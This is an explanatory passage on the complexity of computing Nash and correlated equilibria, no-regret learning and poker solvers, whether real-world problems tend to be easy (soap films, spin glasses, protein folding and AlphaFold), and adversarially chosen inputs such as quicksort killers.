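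Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with four or more players is *PPAD-complete*, so a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. They turned a fixed-point problem into a game where each player interacts with at most three others, then converted that game into one with four players. Their theorem allows tiny errors because the exact probabilities in an equilibrium can be irrational. Two teams soon extended the result to three players, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to two in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007).

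Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) adds that none exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Nash equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour

Economists use Nash equilibria to predict what people and firms will do. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which casts doubt on these predictions because players with limited computing power may never reach one. If a computer can efficiently simulate how players adjust their strategies, those adjustments can't quickly lead to equilibrium in every game unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

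This argument concerns the worst case, and many games are easier. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds exact equilibria of two-player games, takes exponential time on contrived games but does much better in practice. Random games are usually easy too. Suppose two players have n actions each and all payoffs are independent. Each cell of the payoff table is a best reply for each player with probability 1/n, so the n² cells contain one pure equilibrium on average. As n grows, the probability of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and a program can find it by checking every cell.

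Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) proved in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* that, for some fixed level of random noise in the payoffs, finding an equilibrium of the altered game remains PPAD-hard under randomized reductions. Spielman and Teng had hoped that small random changes to the payoffs would make every game easy, just as they make the simplex method fast. Chen, Deng and Teng had ruled this out for noise that shrinks as the game grows, but still expected noise of a fixed size to be enough.

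The construction starts with a hard game and replaces each cell with a large block of identical copies. If players spread their choices across a block, the noise averages out and the original payoffs remain. To make players spread their choices, the construction adds a large random zero-sum game whose equilibria all use many actions, even after the noise is added. If the full game has n actions per player, the hard game inside it has only n^0.01. Embedding a hard game with just ten actions per player would therefore take 10¹⁰⁰ actions per player, so the proof doesn't show that noisy games of ordinary size are hard.

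### Approximate Nash equilibria

In an *ε-approximate* Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Theorists scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 so that ε has a fixed meaning.

Lipton and colleagues proved that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses few actions. A slightly simplified version of their argument follows.

1. Take an exact equilibrium and draw k actions at random from each player's strategy. Each player's new strategy is to pick one of these k samples at random.
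2. Consider any action of the first player. Its average payoff against the second player's k samples is close to its payoff against the original strategy. By a standard inequality for averages, the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).
3. There are 2n actions in all, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This is below 1 if k is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², so some choice of samples makes every action accurate.
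4. All the sampled actions were best replies in the exact equilibrium. With these samples, they lose at most ε/2, and any other action gains at most ε/2. So no player can gain more than ε by switching.

With a million actions and ε = 0.1, each player needs at most 3,041 of them. A program can find such strategies by trying every pair of samples, which takes n^O(log n/ε²) steps. This is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning more than polynomial but far less than exponential. It is still impractical, because even with 100 actions per player and ε = 0.5, the sample size k is 48 and there are about 10⁷⁸ pairs to check.

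For ε = 0.5, a much simpler method works. Let i be any action of the first player, j the second player's best reply to i, and k the first player's best reply to j. The first player tosses a coin between i and k, and the second plays j. Each player then makes a best reply at least half the time and loses at most 1 otherwise, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou explain in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* that getting below 0.5 can require each player to use more than log n actions. Their polynomial-time method allows larger sets of actions and lowers ε to about 0.38.

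The best guarantee stayed at 0.3393 for 15 years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022) reached 1/3 in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*. In October 2026, Li and Li lowered it to about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Their algorithm starts from strategies at which no small change reduces the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategy, then mixes these with other strategies. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex to propose algorithms and develop the proof. For symmetric games, where both players have the same choices and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives a guarantee of about 0.293.

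These guarantees are weak. If payoffs range from $0 to $100, a player in a 0.3095-approximate equilibrium might still gain about $31 by switching strategies.

### Rubinstein's lower bound after the refutation of ETH

Rubinstein proved that the sampling method is nearly optimal for some small fixed ε, assuming "ETH for PPAD". This is the assumption that End-of-a-Line takes 2^Ω̃(n) steps, where n is the total size of the two circuits and Ω̃(n) means at least n divided by some power of log n.

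The proof turns circuits of size n into a game with N actions per player, where log N is only slightly more than √n. If solving the circuit problem takes about 2ⁿ steps, solving the game takes about 2^((log N)²), or N^(log N). The sampling method takes about this long when ε is fixed. Under a related assumption, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends this result to values of ε that shrink as the game grows, so the 1/ε² in the sampling method's exponent is also nearly the best possible.

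The refutation of ETH does not refute Rubinstein's assumption. The new 3-SAT algorithms divide the exponent by less than √(log n), and the Ω̃ in the assumption already allows for that saving. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also extends the lower bound to every fixed ε below 1, for games with a large enough fixed number of players.

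A version without the tilde is now false. A standard translation turns two circuits of size n into a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables, whose solutions correspond to the ends of lines, so the new algorithms also solve End-of-a-Line in 2^o(n) steps. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states the assumption without the tilde, but the theorem it takes from Rubinstein requires only the weaker version.

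The looser form now has less support. Rubinstein gave two reasons for thinking it unlikely to fail: lower bounds for algorithms that run the circuits without looking inside them, and researchers' wide use of ETH itself. The second reason no longer holds, and the first doesn't cover algorithms that read the circuits, as the new ones do. Roughgarden had already asked in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) how plausible the assumption was for someone who accepted ETH. The older Satisfiability Hypothesis can't replace it, because nobody knows a suitable reduction from SAT to PPAD problems.

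Only a much larger saving would overturn the lower bound completely. Boodaghians and colleagues point out that this would happen if End-of-a-Line took only about 2^√n steps. Since √n is close to log N, the proof would then show only that solving the game takes about N steps, which doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Correlated equilibrium

Drivers at a real crossroads avoid the problem by obeying a traffic light. Robert Aumann generalized this idea in 1974 with the *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

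In the crossroads game, let a be the probability that the mediator tells both drivers to stop, b that only the second may go, c that only the first may go, and d that both should go. The best correlated equilibrium for the two drivers together maximizes 8a + 6b + 6c subject to:

- 4a + b ≥ 5a, so that the first driver obeys "stop"
- 5c ≥ 4c + d, so that the first driver obeys "go"
- 4a + c ≥ 5a, so that the second driver obeys "stop"
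- 5b ≥ 4b + d, so that the second driver obeys "go"
- a + b + c + d = 1, with no probability below zero.

This is a linear program. A traffic light, with b = c = 1/2, satisfies the conditions and gives each driver 3 on average, compared with 2.5 for the coin tosses. The best solution is a = b = c = 1/3, which gives each driver 3.33 on average and never causes a crash. A driver told to stop doesn't know whether the other driver was told to stop too. Stopping and going then both earn 2.5 on average, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying.

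In a Nash equilibrium, the two players randomize independently, so the probability of each outcome is the product of their individual probabilities, which makes the equilibrium conditions nonlinear. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator chooses the outcome probabilities directly, so the conditions are linear. With 100 actions per player, the linear program has 10,000 variables and 19,800 conditions ensuring that players follow the mediator's recommendations, which an ordinary solver can handle. A solution always exists because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

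### Learning without regret

Players can also approach a weaker kind of equilibrium without a mediator, by learning from repeated play. A player's *regret* after T rounds is how much more the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. The *multiplicative weights* method keeps average regret small:

1. Give each of the n actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action with probability proportional to its weight.
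3. Multiply each action's weight by e^(ηr), where r is the payoff between 0 and 1 that it earned or would have earned, and η is a small positive number. Then start the next round.

To see why this works, let G be the player's total expected payoff and B the total payoff of the best fixed action. In a round with expected payoff g, the sum of all weights grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8), by a standard inequality. After T rounds, the sum is therefore at most n·e^(ηG + η²T/8). But the best action alone has weight e^(ηB), so

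B − G ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln n / T) makes the average regret at most √(ln n / (2T)). This bound falls to 0.01 after about 34,500 rounds for 1,000 actions, and after twice as many for a million actions. The bound holds whatever the other players do, even if they know the method, as long as they can't predict its random choices. A player who sees only the payoff of the chosen action needs at least on the order of n rounds, as Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) note in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*.

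Suppose that every player's average regret over T rounds is at most ε, and a mediator picks one of those rounds uniformly at random and tells each player to repeat their action from it. A player who obeys expects to earn their average payoff over the T rounds. If the others obey, switching to any fixed action would raise that expected payoff by at most ε, because the player's average regret is at most ε. The mediator's distribution over joint actions is therefore an approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This result concerns only the record of past rounds, so the play itself may keep changing forever.

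### Poker

In two-player games where one player wins what the other loses, if both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players' average regret is at most ε, and the first player wins v per round on average. No fixed action would have won the first player more than v + ε per round against the second player's average strategy. No fixed action would have reduced the second player's loss below v − ε per round against the first player's average strategy. If both use their average strategies, the first player therefore wins between v − ε and v + ε per round, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching.

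A linear program can also find these equilibria, so two-player poker is not one of the hard games in the PPAD results. It is difficult because of its size. A strategy must specify an action for every situation, so a game with 30 situations and three actions in each has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, strategies. *Counterfactual regret minimization*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, tracks regret separately for each action in each situation, which takes only 90 numbers in this example. Low regret in every situation implies low regret overall.

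In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method to compute a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and more than 10¹⁴ decision points. Against this strategy, a perfect opponent would win on average only about a thousandth of a big blind (a standard opening bet) per hand. Two years later Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. That game is too large to solve directly, so Libratus first solved a simplified version and then refined its strategy during play.

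Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. With six players, low regret no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium, so the two-player proof doesn't explain Pluribus's success.

### What coarse equilibria allow

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, following the mediator only has to be at least as good for each player, on average, as always playing the same action. This can allow obviously bad choices. Suppose two friends can each go to café A, go to café B or stay at home. Meeting at a café is worth 3 to each, going to a café alone is worth 1, and staying at home is worth 0, so staying at home is always the worst choice. If a mediator sends both to A, both to B or both home with probability 1/3 each, they earn 2 on average. A friend who always went to the same café would earn 3 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages about 1.67. The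 mediator's plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each friend stays at home a third of the time.

Multiplicative weights would not lead to this plan, because the weight on staying at home would soon become tiny compared with the weight on going to a café. But a low-regret guarantee alone doesn't rule it out. Low regret also doesn't prevent sellers from keeping prices above the competitive level, according to *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026).

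Equilibria can also be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, so multiplicative weights leads both players to betray, although both would do better if they cooperated. But Lipton and colleagues cite a theorem by Adrian Vetta that in a broad class of games, every Nash equilibrium yields at least half the best possible total benefit. Similar guarantees hold for players with low regret in some routing games and auctions.

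Correlation also requires a shared signal. Players who want to repeat a random past round must all pick the same round, so they need a common record and a shared random number. If the friends each draw independently from their own histories, they may end up at different cafés.

### Swap regret

A stricter measure, *swap regret*, rules out the friends' plan. It is how much more a player would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another, such as going to A whenever they had chosen to stay at home. If all players have low average swap regret, their record of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, not just a coarse one. Low swap regret also protects a learner from manipulation by opponents. Some common methods with low ordinary regret lack this protection, as Peng and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated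 equilibria*.

Older methods needed about n log n/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, Dagan and colleagues reduced this to (log n/ε)^O(1/ε), which for fixed ε is only a power of log n. Dagan and colleagues start with any method that brings ordinary regret down to ε in M rounds and run d copies of it at different speeds:

- The fastest copy updates every round and restarts after M rounds. The next updates every M rounds and restarts after M², and so on. The player's strategy is the average of all d copies.
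- While a slow copy's strategy stays fixed, swapping its actions can earn at most as much as the best fixed action in that period. The next faster copy, which starts afresh at the beginning of the period, earns within ε of this.
- The gain from swapping one copy's actions is therefore at most ε plus the difference between its payoff and the next copy's. Added over all copies, these differences come to at most 1. Dividing by d gives an average swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after Mᵈ rounds.

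Ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 10²¹ rounds for 1,000 strategies and a swap regret of 0.2, while the older bound is about 170,000. The new method needs fewer rounds when the number of strategies is enormous, as in poker. For 10¹⁰⁰ strategies, the bounds are about 10³⁰ and 10¹⁰⁴ rounds. Both teams also proved that the number of rounds must grow rapidly as ε shrinks unless it is nearly proportional to n.

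The new methods also show that approximate correlated equilibria can take far less communication to find than approximate Nash equilibria, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If two players have n actions each and know only their own payoffs, they can find an approximate correlated equilibrium, for a fixed ε, by exchanging a number of bits that grows as a power of log n. For an approximate Nash equilibrium with small enough ε, they must exchange nearly n² bits in the worst case, about as many as there are cells in the payoff table. Players who only observe each other's choices therefore can't always learn to play even an approximate Nash equilibrium quickly, however powerful their computers are.

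### Games with many strategies or several stages

Correlated equilibria are easy to compute when a program can list every action. In a *polytope game*, each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities, such as a way to divide traffic among many routes. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in October 2026 that finding a highly accurate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Their result applies when the program must list the recommended combinations of strategies. For a fixed, moderate accuracy, the 2023 methods still run in polynomial time on many large games, including poker-like games with a manageable number of situations.

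*Markov games* have several stages, and the players' actions affect which situation comes next. The natural method of solving the last stage first and working backwards can fail if players see all their recommendations in advance. In an example from *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), a player can take a guaranteed payoff of 1.25 or continue to a second stage, where a mediator's coin decides whether the player gets 2 or 1. Continuing looks better because its average payoff is 1.5, but a player who already knows that the coin has given 1 will take the 1.25.

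Their algorithm avoids this by choosing, at every stage, a correlated equilibrium in which each player expects almost the same payoff whichever recommendation they receive. For a fixed number of players and stages, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, with an exponent that grows with the number of players. They also proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for many players, even with only two stages, if the mediator draws the recommendations for different situations independently.

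In discounted Markov games, which have no last stage and in which players value later payoffs less, even coarse correlated equilibria can be hard to compute if each player's strategy may depend only on the current state and not on time. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for learning in these games and shows that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely if Rubinstein's assumption holds.

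## The argument that problems in nature and society are typically easy

Solvers succeed on many industrial formulas, maps and schedules. One possible explanation for all these successes is that the world rarely produces hard instances. The strongest form of this argument has four premises.

1. The instances that agents meet come from processes that have limited computing power, act mostly between neighbours, and build large things out of smaller stable ones.
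2. Such processes leave regularities in what they produce, such as repeated parts and few strong links between distant parts.
3. Algorithms can use these regularities, and learning systems can discover them.
4. Agents rarely need a perfect answer, and they can often change a problem that they can't solve.

Therefore, on most of the instances an agent meets, some fast method finds a good enough answer, even if the problem is NP-hard. This claim is compatible with P ≠ NP, but it is about which instances occur, so it needs evidence about the world as well as theorems.

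### Hierarchy and weak links

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave an early version of the first two premises in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unit they are working on falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of a call is 1% for each part added, Tempus must place about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora only about 1,200. Simon concludes that hierarchies are common in nature because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

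Simon also argues that most hierarchies are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that parts interact strongly within a unit and weakly between units. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach almost the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the remaining temperature changes.

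A search can be much shorter when a problem splits into independent parts. If 100 true-or-false variables form ten independent groups of ten, a program can search each group separately, which takes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Adding five variables that affect every group multiplies this by only 2⁵ = 32.

### Why physical data suit neural networks

A neural network that classifies pictures has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible pictures. There are so many yes-or-no functions of 260 binary inputs that specifying a typical one takes more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that networks succeed because physics produces only a tiny, unusually simple share of the possible functions.

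One of their examples is a microphone that records air pressure at n moments. They describe the probability of each recording by a formula for its negative logarithm, which physicists would treat as an energy. For n = 1,000:

- If the formula contains only products of at most two pressures, it has 501,501 coefficients.
- If only neighbouring moments interact, about 2,000 remain.
- If the same rule applies at every moment, three remain.

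Formulas in physics typically involve products of only two to four variables. Many natural objects also arise in a sequence of simple steps, and a neural network with many layers can undo those steps one at a time.

Lin and colleagues state the limits of their argument. When an observer sees only some of the variables in a simple system, as most agents do, the distribution of those variables is usually complicated. The argument also shows that a small network exists, but not that training will find it. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work.

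### Soap films and spin glasses

If natural processes solved NP-hard problems, they might be a shortcut to the answers. The standard example is the NP-hard *Steiner tree* problem, which is to connect a set of points by the shortest network of lines, with extra junctions allowed. When someone dips two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, a film forms that connects the pegs, and its energy is lowest when its length is shortest. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in 2004 that P = NP because the film quickly settles into the shortest network and a computer can simulate the film efficiently.

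However, the film can settle into a network that is not the shortest. With four pegs at the corners of a 3 cm by 4 cm rectangle, the shortest network has two junctions joined by a line parallel to the long sides, and a total length of 9.20 cm. If that line runs parallel to the short sides instead, the total length is 9.93 cm. No small movement shortens this second network, so a film that forms it will stay that way.

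Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, tried the experiment with three to seven pegs. The soap film usually formed the shortest network for three or four pegs, but did worse with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network, and some films didn't connect all the pegs.

Certain magnetic materials, called *spin glasses*, get stuck in the same way. Each atom points up or down. Some neighbouring pairs have lower energy when their atoms point in the same direction, and others when they point in opposite directions. If all three pairs among three atoms have lower energy when opposite, at most two of the pairs can be opposite at once. Finding the lowest-energy arrangement is NP-complete in general, and maximum cut is the case in which every pair has lower energy when opposite. A real spin glass doesn't reach this arrangement either and can stay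 in one with higher energy for a very long time.

These experiments support a limited version of the argument. Predicting what a film or a magnet will do doesn't require solving an NP-hard problem, because the material doesn't solve one. But an engineer who needs the shortest network still has to solve an NP-hard problem.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most natural proteins fold quickly into one particular shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids would need 10²⁷ years to try all its possible shapes.

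In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, Unger and Moult (1993) proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the lowest-energy conformation of every chain in their model. Each amino acid occupies one cell of a three-dimensional grid, and consecutive ones must be in neighbouring cells. Every pair of amino acids contributes an energy that depends on their types and the distance between them. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of arranging n items in a row so that strongly connected items are close together. Unger and Moult turn the items into amino acids and put 3n + 2 neutral ones between each consecutive pair, so the chain can loop from any position in the row to any other. They choose the energies so that a conformation with any item outside the row has too much energy to be optimal.

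No real protein has energies like these. But Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that the problem is still NP-complete on a flat grid with just two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water and those that don't. In this model, a chain scores a point for each pair of water-avoiding amino acids that are next to each other on the grid but not consecutive in the chain. A chain of four with water-avoiding ends scores one point if it bends into a square and none if it stays straight.

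Natural proteins fold anyway because they are not typical chains. According to *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, random sequences of amino acids generally have no unique shape that they settle into, as the hardness results would suggest. Evolution has kept sequences that fold reliably, since an organism can't depend on a protein with an unpredictable shape. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* describes these sequences as *minimally frustrated*, meaning that the forces between their parts mostly favour the same final shape, so nearly every small step towards lower energy also leads towards that shape. Some proteins, such as prions, can still misfold and cause disease. Aaronson adds that if someone built an artificial protein to represent a hard 3-SAT formula, there would be no reason to expect it to fold quickly.

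In 2016, protein folding was still a reasonable example of a natural problem that computers might never solve. Ramez Naam had used it to argue that AI would progress slowly. lazygraduatestudent, a complexity theorist in an online discussion, listed it with airline scheduling, proving theorems and finding bugs in programs. Four years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most protein shapes accurately enough for laboratory work. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), co-written by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explains that the system learned from about 150,000 known structures. It takes seconds per protein, and within a year it had predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins.

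AlphaFold's success is strong evidence, in one field, for the argument that real-world problems have structure that makes them easier to solve, but it isn't evidence that P = NP. AlphaFold learned which shapes evolved proteins take, partly by comparing each sequence with those of related proteins. It doesn't find the lowest-energy shape for every possible chain of amino acids.

AlphaFold also leaves much of the original problem open. AlphaFold 2 gives a single static structure, whereas proteins move and change shape as they work. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules fit together, but cellular processes involve long cascades of many molecules. Hassabis describes simulating even a simple yeast cell as a future goal.

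The reverse task is to choose a sequence that folds into a desired shape. *Protein Design is NP-hard* (Pierce and Winfree, 2002) proved that finding the best sequence is also intractable in the worst case. But many sequences fold into the same shape, so a designer who needs only one that works has many possible solutions.

### Problems that people make easy

People, like evolution, can select for instances that are easy to handle. A school that lets pupils choose any four of twenty subjects has to schedule the lessons so that nobody has two at once. Deciding whether a given number of time slots is enough is a graph colouring problem, which is NP-hard. Many schools avoid this problem by sorting the subjects into four blocks and letting pupils choose one from each. All lessons in a block take place at the same time, so clashes are impossible. But a pupil can't take both physics and music if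 they are in the same block.

Engineers divide circuits into modules they can test separately, and lawyers reuse standard clauses whose meaning courts have settled. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of warehouses with lines or barcodes on the floor, which spare robots the harder task of recognizing where they are. Gwern also cites John von Neumann's idea that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

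lazygraduatestudent replied that some problems are hard without being unstable, such as working out who would win from a random position in the board game Go under perfect play. Gwern answered that Go positions don't arise naturally. Even so, redesign is not always possible. A school can change its timetable rules, but a doctor can't redesign a patient's immune system to make an illness easier to diagnose.

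Simon thought that societies, too, are nearly decomposable, since people deal mostly with their own family or department, and the price of one good depends mainly on a few others. He allowed for exceptions such as consumer spending, which is strongly linked to most industries. *Simon on complexity* (2013) judges this picture of society significantly incomplete in light of later work on complex adaptive systems.

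### Solved problems are a biased sample

The examples in favour of the argument are mostly successes, and people hear less about problems that nobody could solve. Simon raised this doubt in 1962, suggesting that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He thought that the tendency of evolution to favour stable units was at least half the explanation for the hierarchies we see, but left open how much our limits as observers contribute.

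The same bias affects AI's successes in science. Hassabis looks for problems that have a huge number of possible combinations, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. These sensible criteria make success more likely, so the results don't show how AI would do on scientific problems in general. Protein folding is less affected by this bias, because sceptics had chosen it as an example of a hard problem before anyone solved it.

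### Structure that doesn't help

A problem can have all the regularities the argument relies on and still be hard. In a spin glass, atoms interact only with their neighbours, and the energy involves products of only two variables. The energy of a block of 10 × 10 × 10 atoms can be described with 2,700 values, one for each pair of neighbours. This is a simple system by the standards of Lin and colleagues. According to *Computational Complexity in Physics*, finding its lowest-energy arrangement takes polynomial time if the atoms form a single flat layer, but adding a second layer makes the problem NP-complete.

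Simon's near-decomposability, in which modules are only weakly linked, also helps more with approximate prediction than with satisfying exact constraints. A prediction of a room's temperature that ignores a little heat from the next room is only slightly wrong. But in a logical formula, a clause that connects two modules is as binding as a clause within one. If each module has many solutions but few of them fit together, a program that solves the modules separately may have to try a vast number of combinations. This may partly explain why modularity alone doesn't make SAT formulas easy.

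### Optimization and tight constraints

Competition may push instances towards the hardest region. Suppose an airline needs at least 37 planes for its timetable. A program can easily find a schedule for 45 planes, and simple counting may show that 25 are too few. Deciding whether 36 are enough is likely to be far harder, much as random formulas are hardest near the satisfiability threshold. Planes are expensive, so the airline has a strong incentive to find out. lazygraduatestudent notes that airlines work hard on scheduling and probably still don't find the best schedules.

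Proteins show a mild form of this effect. *Intermediates*, a review of folding experiments, describes a small protein unit whose function depends on a loop of six amino acids. When researchers replaced the loop with shorter, more flexible sequences, the unit folded almost ten times faster. Selection for function had slowed folding, but not enough to make the protein fail.

This objection is easy to answer for many users. An airline, for example, can often afford a spare plane if having one makes a hard problem easy. Some instances can also be solved to proven optimality, including some travelling salesman maps with tens of thousands of cities. The objection is stronger when a difference of a few percent decides which competitor wins, or when any error counts as failure.

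### Simple processes that produce hard instances

A process with limited computing power can still produce hard instances. Drawing random 3-SAT clauses near the satisfiability threshold takes a fraction of a second, and a spin glass forms when a suitable alloy cools. One-way functions, if they exist, can also produce hard instances, and Li and Vitányi's theorem shows that instances with short descriptions can be hard too.

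The boldest version of the argument is the conjecture in Hassabis's Nobel lecture (2024) that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern that nature generates or contains. Computers are part of nature, and an encrypted file is a pattern that a computer generates, so the conjecture, taken literally, is false if secure encryption exists. In 2026, Hassabis suggested more cautiously that most natural systems may be learnable because they have a stable structure that has survived over time. Hassabis also suspects that P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues treat cryptography as an exception, since its purpose is to produce patterns that look random.

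Besides encryption, the exceptions include many tasks that require working backwards. It is usually feasible to compute what a fast process will do next if its rules and starting state are known, though for some quantum systems this may need a quantum computer. It can be much harder to infer the starting state from the result, as in diagnosis, or to choose a starting state that leads to a desired result, as in design. The argument that problems in nature are typically easy is most convincing for predicting stable systems, and weaker for inference and optimization.

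### Measurements that could settle the question

Existing benchmarks can't show how common hard instances are, because of how their organizers select the instances. A better sample would consist of problems recorded before anyone knew whether they could be solved. Several hundred hospitals, airlines and factories could log every scheduling problem they faced for a month, including those that staff settled by hand or gave up on. Researchers would translate the problems into a standard form, run the best solvers on them with a fixed time limit, and report how far each answer could be from the optimum. If the abandoned problems were about as easy as the others, the survivorship objection would be much weaker.

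Three further experiments could show why the instances are easy or hard:

- **Size.** Collect instances of increasing size from the same source and check whether the solving time grows polynomially or exponentially.
- **Structure.** Reconnect the variables at random while keeping the number and length of the constraints. If solvers then take much longer, and the instance is no closer to its threshold, the original connections were helping.
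- **Slack.** Add or remove a little time, money or equipment and solve the instance again. This shows whether real users work near the point where the problem is hardest.

A similar comparison for proteins would test structure prediction on natural sequences, newly designed sequences, and random sequences shown in laboratory experiments to have a stable shape. If accuracy fell sharply on the random sequences, the predictor would depend on regularities produced by evolution. If it didn't, the predictor would have learned something more general about how protein chains fold.

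## Adversaries who choose hard instances

The argument that natural instances are mostly easy assumes that nobody chooses them to make an agent fail. Opponents in games, hackers and people who encrypt messages do choose instances this way. Their power depends on whether an instance defeats one algorithm or every efficient one, and on whether these adversaries can predict what the solver will do.

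### Randomization and Yao's principle

Suppose a firm has two programs for the same task, and a rival can send it one of two instances. The table gives the running times in minutes.

| | Instance X | Instance Y |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 7 |
| Program B | 5 | 3 |

A rival who knows which program the firm uses can choose an instance that takes 7 minutes with A or 5 minutes with B. If the firm picks its program at random, running A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, each of the two instances takes 4 minutes on average. The rival can't raise this average without knowing the outcome of the random draw.

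The rival can randomize too. If it sends X or Y with probability 1/2 each, both programs take 4 minutes on average, so the firm can't average less than 4. The two averages are equal because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In 1977 Andrew Yao applied the theorem to algorithms. By *Yao's principle*, the best average time a randomized algorithm can guarantee on every instance equals the average time of the best deterministic algorithm on the worst distribution of instances.

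Caching shows how much randomization can help. If a cache holds 10,000 pages, an adversary can make any deterministic eviction rule miss 10,000 times as often as a planner who knows the future. The best randomized rules miss only about 9.8 times as often as the planner, apart from a fixed number of extra misses.

Yao's principle also shows that no rule can improve on 9.8. Suppose each request is for a random page out of 10,001. One page is always missing from fast memory, so every rule misses once in 10,001 requests on average. The planner evicts the page whose next request is furthest away and misses about once in 98,000 requests.

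Randomization helps only if the programs are slow on different instances. If both programs took 7 minutes on Y, any random choice between them would also take 7 minutes.

### Inputs aimed at one program

In 1999 Douglas McIlroy published a program that finds bad inputs for almost any version of quicksort. Quicksort gets information about its list only by comparing pairs of items, so McIlroy's program supplies the result of each comparison without fixing the items' values in advance. It treats items that don't have values yet as larger than all those that do. When quicksort compares two items without values, the program gives one of them the next smallest value, preferring the item that quicksort seems to be using to split the list. That item is then smaller than almost all the others, so the split removes only a few items.

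The final values form an ordinary list that slows down the same program every time. For a million items in random order, the simplest quicksort makes about 25 million comparisons, which take 0.025 seconds at a billion per second. On its worst inputs it makes 500 billion, which take over eight minutes.

Choosing the splitting item at random makes the recorded list harmless. But McIlroy's program can still make a randomized quicksort slow if it supplies the comparison results during the run, because it can then adapt them to the random choices. David Musser had already proposed a safer remedy in 1997. If the splits become too uneven, his version switches to a method that takes on the order of n log n steps on every list.

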